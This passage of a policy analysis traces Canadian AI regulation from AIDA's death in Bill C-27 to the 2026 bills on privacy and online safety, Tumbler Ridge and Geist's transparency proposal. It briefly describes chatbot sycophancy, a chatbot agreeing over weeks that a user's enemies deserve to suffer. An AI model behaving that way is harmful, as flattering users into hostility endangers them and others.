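Krishnamurthy and Scassa appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 26 October 2023. Krishnamurthy, who had by then moved to the University of Colorado, said the law should forbid some uses of AI and match its other requirements to the level of risk.

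Michael Geist, a member of the Centre who holds the Canada Research Chair in Internet and E-commerce Law, testified at the same meeting. He had first appeared before a Commons committee in March 1999, on the bill that became PIPEDA, and said he had not realized then that the choices made in it would last for decades. He told the members to assume that the new rules would still apply in 2035 or even 2040, and therefore to put getting them right ahead of finishing them quickly.

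Geist also complained that he could not read the amendments he was supposed to comment on. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had announced them in September and described them in a letter on 3 October, but the committee still had no text of the amendments to the AI part. Geist said this "broke the hearings", because witnesses were discussing an old version of the bill. The letter had listed search engines and social media among the high-impact systems, along with policing and health care. Geist wanted search and social media companies to be open about their algorithms, but he found the classification "very puzzling" and knew of no other country that had adopted it. He suggested shelving the AI part or studying it separately.

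Jane Bailey, Jacquelyn Burkell and Brenda McPhail criticized the bill on equality grounds. Bailey and Valerie Steeves, a criminologist at Ottawa, had led the eQuality Project, which studied young people's privacy and equality online and how companies' use of data affects both. The brief to the committee made a related argument about Bill C-27, that strong privacy law helps prevent discriminatory uses of data. Companies can sort people into groups and treat them differently even after removing their names.

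McPhail objected that AIDA left all systems below the high-impact threshold unregulated. She warned that software that recommends videos or posts may have little effect on one person in a day, but its cumulative effect at election time could change a society. She said the public had never had the chance to discuss whether Parliament should regulate such software, though she did not insist that it should. The brief recommended independent oversight, coverage of law enforcement agencies and new definitions of harm and bias.

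### Champagne's amendments

Champagne sent the committee the full text of the amendments on 28 November 2023. They supplied the missing definition by listing seven classes of use, each of which his department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), explained.

| Class | Uses covered | The government's main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employment | Hiring, pay, promotion, training and dismissal | Software can repeat past discrimination |
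| 2. Services | Whether a person gets a service, of what type, at what cost and how soon | Hidden discrimination, for instance by neighbourhood |
| 3. Biometrics | Identifying people, except to confirm identity with consent; judging behaviour or state of mind | Privacy, psychological harm, and bias by race and gender |
| 4. Online content | Moderating and ranking content, including on search engines and social media | Effects on expression and on society as a whole |
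| 5. Health | Health care and emergency services, except medical devices | Safety and discrimination |
| 6. Courts and tribunals | Decisions about a party to a case | Individual rights and the rule of law |
| 7. Policing | Tools that assist peace officers | Human rights |

Cabinet could have changed the list, but only after considering the effects on society and human rights, and whether another law already regulated the use well enough. That partly answered the complaint about collective harm. But the combined text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows that the definition of harm stayed the same. Under the amendments, the biased hiring system would clearly have been high-impact, and its supplier would have had to assess its "adverse impacts", a term not limited to impacts on individuals.

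The amendments also added rules for general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots. Before releasing one, a company would have had to assess its foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognize AI-generated content, and have a third party check its compliance. Any AI system that someone might mistake for a human would have had to identify itself as AI.

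The operator of a high-impact or general-purpose system would have had to shut it down and report to the commissioner if the system had caused serious harm or its safeguards against serious harm did not work. The operator could have restarted it only after improving the safeguards. This duty was tougher than the original duty to notify the minister, but it would have covered fewer incidents because the original duty applied to material harm.

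Champagne made some concessions on enforcement. The commissioner gained powers to enter business premises, test systems and conduct audits, and had to refuse a minister's request for an audit without reasonable grounds. But the commissioner stayed inside the department, and only the minister could order a company to fix or withdraw a system. Federal departments remained exempt. The government replied that the Directive and the constitution's Charter of Rights already bound them, and that AIDA would cover companies selling high-impact systems across provincial borders to police, courts and hospitals. Search engines and social media stayed on the list despite Geist's objection.

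The government said the changes brought AIDA closer to the EU AI Act, on which European negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. Both set duties according to how people use a system, and under the amendments AIDA's duties, like the EU's, would have begun when a system reached the market. Unlike AIDA, which banned no technology, the EU law bans some uses. It also reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those that pose systemic risks, initially models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold AIDA did not have.

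Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at Ottawa, had compared European and American AI law in the 2021 collection that Scassa and Martin-Bariteau edited. Scassa cited that work when discussing the light federal regulation of AI in the United States, which she thought might partly reflect the division of power between Washington and the states. Canada's division of power creates a similar difficulty, because Parliament could copy the EU's list of risky uses but could not regulate provincial governments as the EU regulates its members' public authorities.

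Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, thought the amended bill regulated far too much. He argued that almost any software for managing employees would fall into the first class, whether or not it was dangerous, and that the definition of harm was loose enough to include hurt feelings. The bill also, he said, contained no principles to limit the regulations that would follow. Sookman wanted existing agencies to develop expertise in AI, so that Health Canada would deal with medical devices and the human rights commission with discrimination. Scassa had also recommended strengthening existing regulators, although she worried about too little protection.

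### The case for passing the bill

In April 2023, dozens of AI researchers and business leaders, including Bengio, signed an open letter supporting AIDA, arguing that the technology was moving too fast for Parliament to delay. Civil society groups replied with their own open letters in 2023 and 2024, asking the government to take AIDA out of Bill C-27 and consult the public before redrafting it.

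The most detailed case for passing AIDA with changes came from Gillian Hadfield, then a professor of law at the University of Toronto and a member of the government's AI advisory council. In *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, Hadfield (2023) urged Parliament to enact the bill as soon as possible but said it had "critical flaws". Like Scassa, she criticized its focus on individual harm, contrasting one person's financial loss with instability across a whole market. She proposed a compulsory registry of the largest AI models, whose developers would confidentially tell the government how they had trained the models and what the models could do.

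Hadfield opposed Champagne's list of classes. The list would cover software that books medical appointments, which is rarely dangerous, and omit a chatbot that replaces a teacher. She preferred to regulate systems by their actual impact. Her approach would fit the risks better, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them, the complaint that had led to the list.

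Hadfield also defended leaving AIDA's rules to regulations, which Scassa had criticized. She made the usual argument that regulations are quicker to change than statutes, and added that experts can make them more precise. But she reported that the government expected to take two years to write AIDA's first regulations, and she wanted temporary "safe harbours" to protect companies that met set standards in the meantime. The two-year wait supports Scassa's view that leaving the rules to regulations does not by itself make a law agile.

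Hadfield argued that regulating AI involves political trade-offs that an elected government should control, and that an independent commissioner might think only about harm. This is a good argument for democratic control, but not for giving that control to the department responsible for promoting the industry, which faces pressure to give harm too little weight.

Champagne himself defended the Act by warning that delay would leave AI systems unregulated for many more years, that people's expectations would be hard to change once the technology was everywhere, and that uncertainty would put off investors. He was right about the wait, since the government did not propose new AI duties for companies until the narrower bills of June 2026. Whether a weak law would have been better than none depends largely on how easily Parliament could have fixed it. Geist had the better evidence on this point.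 PIPEDA required a review every five years, but he recalled that the first review's recommendations had waited years for action and that no effective review had followed.

### The voluntary code and the end of the bill

In September 2023, while the bill was in committee, Champagne announced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or operate advanced generative AI, meant to apply until AIDA took effect. Signatories promised to work towards accountability, safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and robustness, including by testing systems for weaknesses before release and developing ways to detect AI-generated content. Early signatories included BlackBerry, Cohere, OpenText and Telus. The code carried no penalties. Geist told the committee that the government had prepared it "in secret, over the summer" and released it with almost no public discussion.

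The committee began reviewing Bill C-27 clause by clause in 2024 but paused on 29 May, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker. In November it confirmed that the pause would last until at least February 2025. AIDA came last in the bill and the committee never reached it, so members never voted on Champagne's amendments. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the session of Parliament ended the same day. This ended Bill C-27, and because the government had put AIDA and the privacy reforms in the same bill, it also ended the proposed replacement for PIPEDA.

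## Canadian AI law after the Act, 2025 to 2026

After Bill C-27 died, general laws still applied to AI companies. PIPEDA governed their use of personal data, human rights codes prohibited discrimination, and people could sue over false statements. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal had already applied the law on false statements to a chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that it was possible to claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot wrote, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded Moffatt about $650 in damages.

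Laws like these mostly help people who know they have suffered a loss and can prove what caused it. No federal measure replaced AIDA's preventive duties. Quebec had gone further than Ottawa on one point, requiring companies since September 2023 to tell people when software alone makes a decision about them and to explain the decision on request.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

In November 2024, two months before AIDA died, Champagne launched the federal Canadian AI Safety Institute with $50 million over five years to study the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. The National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, funds independent researchers. Early projects dealt with AI-generated evidence in court and with software that treats dialects unequally. The institute also joined an international network of similar bodies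 and backed a British-led fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

The institute cannot force a company to hand over a model for testing, delay a release or fix a fault. It can tell the government that a system is dangerous, but ministers have no AI statute to act under.

### Evan Solomon and "AI for All"

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau as prime minister, appointed the former broadcaster Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. Within a month Solomon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the government would concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. In September he named a task force of more than two dozen people to advise on a new strategy and gave them about a month. Civil society groups protested that the time was too short and that the membership favoured industry. The members did not agree on a common set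 of recommendations and wrote separate reports.

Carney and Solomon launched the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Solomon described it to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 15 June. The government wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12%. It promised $1.5 billion through the federal business development bank, about $700 million to help small companies buy computing power, and up to 90,000 job placements for young people. It also promised to double the safety institute's budget. Raquel Dancho, a Conservative member, calculated that the institute's $50 million was about 2% of the $2.3 billion in the strategy.

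Gabriel Ste-Marie of the Bloc Québécois liked the plans for industry but said that on oversight "there is nothing". He asked whether Solomon would introduce an AI bill like the one in Bill C-27. Solomon answered by citing the strategy's targets for jobs and adoption. He later pointed to two bills the government had introduced that month, one on online safety and one on privacy. Neither is a general AI law. The law firm WeirFoulds wrote in *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law* that AI regulation had been "unbundled" from privacy reform.

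### Bill C-36 and automated decisions

Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. *Bill C-36* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The definition covers a simple scoring formula as well as a neural network. Unlike Quebec's rule, it also covers software that only advises an employee.

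A company would have to publish a general account of how it uses such systems to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on people. It would also have to explain a particular result to the person concerned, if that person asked in writing. Unlike in Quebec, the company would not have to tell people at the time that software had been involved, so people would have to suspect it or find the general account.

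The bill does not define a "similarly significant" effect. Bill C-27 had required an explanation for any "significant impact", and Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36* noted the change in wording. A refused mortgage would surely qualify under either wording. A higher airfare set by software that estimates how much a traveller will pay might not qualify under the new wording, although the government named this kind of "surveillance pricing" as a practice the bill should address.

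Solomon told the committee that there would be transparency when an algorithm makes a decision "about your mortgage or your job". He was right about mortgages, but the bill expressly covers job applicants' data only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. Most Canadians work for provincially regulated employers.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan. Software scores her application and recommends refusal, and a loan officer follows the recommendation. The bill would apply even though the officer made the final decision.

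She writes to the bank to ask for an explanation. The bank has 30 days to reply and can extend this by another 30 if it gives reasons. It must tell her in plain language what types of personal information the system used, where the information came from, and the main factors behind the result. She learns that the system relied on a credit bureau's record of two missed payments, one of which belongs to somebody else with the same name. Once she proves the mistake, the bank must correct its record. She can also write to an employee who can review the decision, but the bill does not require that employee to reconsider the loan or to answer her by any deadline.

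If the bank ignores her first letter, its silence legally counts as a refusal, and she has six months to complain to a new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. The commissioner investigates and, if there are reasonable grounds to believe the bank broke the law, sends it a notice that can include a proposed order to explain the decision. She or the bank can then ask for a review by the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, the new regulator to which the commissioner would belong, but the commissioner may not sit on the review. Either can appeal the result to the Federal Court.

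The regulator could not fine the bank merely for refusing to explain its decision. The bill lists the breaches that carry a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The list includes breaching the duty to publish a general account, but not the duty to explain individual decisions. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could therefore face a penalty of up to $1.5 billion for leaving automated decisions out of its public account. It would risk a fine for ignoring this customer's letter only if it knowingly disobeyed an order that the Commission had made after a review, an offence with a maximum fine of $25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue.

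She could generally sue for damages only after a finding against the bank had become final, and she would have to prove a loss. The bank's explanation would cover only her own case, so she could not tell from it whether the software refused women more often than equally qualified men. The bill's rules on automated decisions do not require the bank to test for such a pattern, though AIDA, with Champagne's amendments, probably would have.

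### The dispute over the new regulator

Solomon argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that Bill C-36 builds trust by giving "a new regulator real power to hold bad actors accountable". The Clearview case had already shown how little the federal Privacy Commissioner could do under PIPEDA.

CIPPIC welcomed the power to make orders and the recognition of privacy as a fundamental right. In its response, *Bill C-36* (2026), it objected to moving oversight of the private sector from the Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer of Parliament, to a commission that the government appoints. It also wanted people to be able to sue without waiting for the regulator.

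The new regulator would be more independent than the AIDA commissioner whom Scassa criticized in 2023. Cabinet would appoint the Commission's five members but could remove them only for cause, and they would work outside the minister's department. Unlike the Privacy Commissioner's appointment, however, theirs would not need Parliament's approval. When using its powers, the Commission would have to consider privacy, the interests of children, and the importance of economic growth and innovation. The need for stronger enforcement does not by itself justify a new body, because the government could have given the Privacy Commissioner the power to make orders.

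CIPPIC also wanted to keep the word "meaningful" for consent, which the bill replaces with "valid", because people should understand what they are agreeing to. On the exception for a company's "legitimate interest", which had divided Scassa and McPhail in 2023, CIPPIC took a middle position. It preferred an explicit exception to pretending that people consent to everything companies do, provided that the exception stays narrow. A company would have to assess the effects on privacy first and could not use the exception to influence a person's behaviour.

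One of Scassa's warnings went unheeded. Bill C-36 still leaves the scope of the "publicly available" exception to regulations.

The new rules are also years away. Bill C-36 places its regulator inside a commission that Bill C-34, the online safety bill, would create, and the privacy rules cannot take effect until that commission legally exists. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) did not expect Bill C-36 to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cited his estimate of about 2030. The estimate is plausible because Parliament must pass both bills, and the government must then appoint the commission's members, hire staff and write regulations. The woman who was refused a loan would have to rely on PIPEDA until the new rules take effect.

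### Chatbots after Tumbler Ridge

Bill C-34 has moved faster, partly because of a mass shooting in February 2026 that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous year over violent content. It had considered telling the police, but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. After the shooting, politicians asked when a chatbot company should have to report a user.

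The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind major chatbots and on large social media platforms. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products communicate harmful content, and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The bill also includes a duty to label synthetic content. Companies would set out their precautions in digital safety plans for the new Commission to assess.

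Geist had argued in March, soon after the shooting, for more transparency instead of mandatory reports to police. A company that must report dangerous users has a reason to monitor everyone's conversations, and people tell chatbots things they might not tell a doctor. Many users who write about violence are angry, frightened or working on a novel. Reporting one of them means acting on a prediction, as with the no-fly list that Kerr and Earle discuss. Geist also told a Senate committee in May that banning children from social media and chatbots was bad policy. He described Bill C-34 as a risky "trust us" bet because so much depends on the new Commission.

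Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect would depend on the details. Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted more on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Sycophancy is a good test of the bill because a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon may not catch it. A chatbot can do harm by agreeing, over weeks of conversation, that a user's enemies deserve to suffer, even if no single message breaks a rule.

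Geist and Leyton-Brown disagree less than they appear to. Geist objects mainly to surveillance of users, while Leyton-Brown wants companies to change how the product behaves, which they can do without reporting anyone. They conflict most over crisis protocols, because a company must detect a threat of violence before it can respond. How much privacy users lose will depend on whether those protocols direct users to help or alert the police, and on how certain the company must be before it alerts anyone.

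By November the House of Commons heritage committee was hearing witnesses on the bill. A pediatrician urged the government to pass it quickly (The Canadian Press, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked for a more independent Commission, protection of users' rights in the safety plans and a different approach to checking ages (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

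Age checks have become the main dispute. Social media companies would have to bar users under 16 until the Commission had approved their safety plans, and the Commission might not be operating when the ban began. People who looked close to 16 might have to provide photo identification or a face scan. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised the committee to delay the ban until the Commission could assess the plans. She also wanted the bill to state that the plans must cover addictive design and content recommendation systems.

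At the start of December 2026 the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Marc Miller, the culture minister, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill and said he was open to changes. The government has a majority, so the bill is less likely than AIDA to die in committee. Bill C-36 started more slowly and in late August had received only first reading, its formal introduction, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026).

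Geist follows these debates on his Law Bytes podcast. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280* (2026), released on 26 October, he reviewed the state of the digital bills as both houses of Parliament were starting hearings.

### A proposed AI Transparency Act

In September 2026 Geist proposed a different kind of AI law in a submission to a government consultation on transparency. His AI Transparency Act would have three parts:

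- AI companies would publish their safety policies, including their rules for deciding when to escalate a dangerous conversation.
- Developers would disclose which works they had used to train their models.
- Companies would report each year on how often governments and police had demanded data about their users.

The first part responds to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Before it, the public did not know OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, so it could not debate whether that threshold was too high. The third part deals with the opposite risk, that companies give the authorities too much information. Geist called transparency the most practical and broadly supported foundation for AI regulation, and linked the lack of it to low public trust.

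The proposal avoids some of the problems that defeated AIDA. Parliament would not have to define a high-impact system or decide how much risk is acceptable before requiring a company to publish its policies. California set a precedent in 2025 with a law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety frameworks. But a disclosure rule would not require any company to make its chatbot safer, and a company could comply by publishing a weak policy and following it. Disclosure would still let customers, journalists and legislators object, and it would give a later regulator evidence about what companies do.

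Geist did not think the two bills already before Parliament would fill the gap. Bill C-36 was too far off, and he argued that the labelling duty in Bill C-34 did not fully solve the problem of identifying misleading synthetic content. Someone who wants to deceive voters can use software whose maker ignores Canadian law, and viewers who expect labels may then trust an unlabelled fake.

### Copyright and training data

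The second part of Geist's proposal concerns an older dispute over text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections of text, images or other data. This usually requires making copies, and training a generative AI model can involve copying millions of books, articles and pictures. Canadian copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining, but it allows "fair dealing" for purposes that include research, and the Supreme Court of Canada has interpreted research broadly enough to cover work done for profit. It is less clear whether fair dealing covers training a commercial chatbot, because courts also consider how much someone copied, what alternatives existed and how the copying affects the market for the work.

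Geist has argued since 2017 that this uncertainty holds back Canadian AI, and has supported a copyright exception for text and data mining. Japan and the European Union have such exceptions, although copyright owners in the EU can opt out of commercial mining. His case is strongest for a university laboratory that wants to search thousands of medical papers for a pattern. The laboratory has lawful access to the papers, does not republish them and cannot negotiate with every publisher. A House of Commons committee recommended an exception for this kind of analysis in 2019, before generative AI became a consumer product.

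Writers, musicians and publishers reply that generative AI differs from analysis because it can produce substitutes for the works it was trained on. They want companies to ask permission and pay. Some news publishers already sell licences to AI developers, which weakens the argument that licensing is impossible, at least for large collections with a single owner. An exception that covered commercial training would remove much of the reason to buy a licence.

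An exception limited to research would address much of Geist's concern about laboratories but would not settle the dispute over chatbots. Disclosure of training data would help creators whichever side won on the exception, because a novelist who does not know whether a company copied her book cannot license it or sue. When Ste-Marie asked Solomon in June how he would protect creators, the minister did not address consent but mentioned an advisory group on AI and culture and $50 million to help creators use AI "on their own terms".

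The courts may settle part of it first. In November 2024, Postmedia, The Globe and Mail, The Canadian Press, CBC/Radio-Canada and the publisher of the Toronto Star sued OpenAI in Ontario for copying their journalism to train its models. OpenAI argued that the Ontario court had no authority over the case, much as Clearview had argued in British Columbia. In November 2025, a judge ruled that the case could go ahead in Ontario but did not decide whether the training broke copyright law. CanLII, a non-profit that publishes court decisions online, sued the legal AI company Caseway in British Columbia for allegedly copying CanLII's database in bulk.

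In July 2024, CIPPIC asked the Federal Court to cancel or correct a copyright registration that names an AI program as co-author of an image called *Suryast*. CIPPIC argued that only a person can be an author. The image's owner, Ankit Sahni, had obtained the registration from the Canadian Intellectual Property Office, which does not check whether a named author is human.
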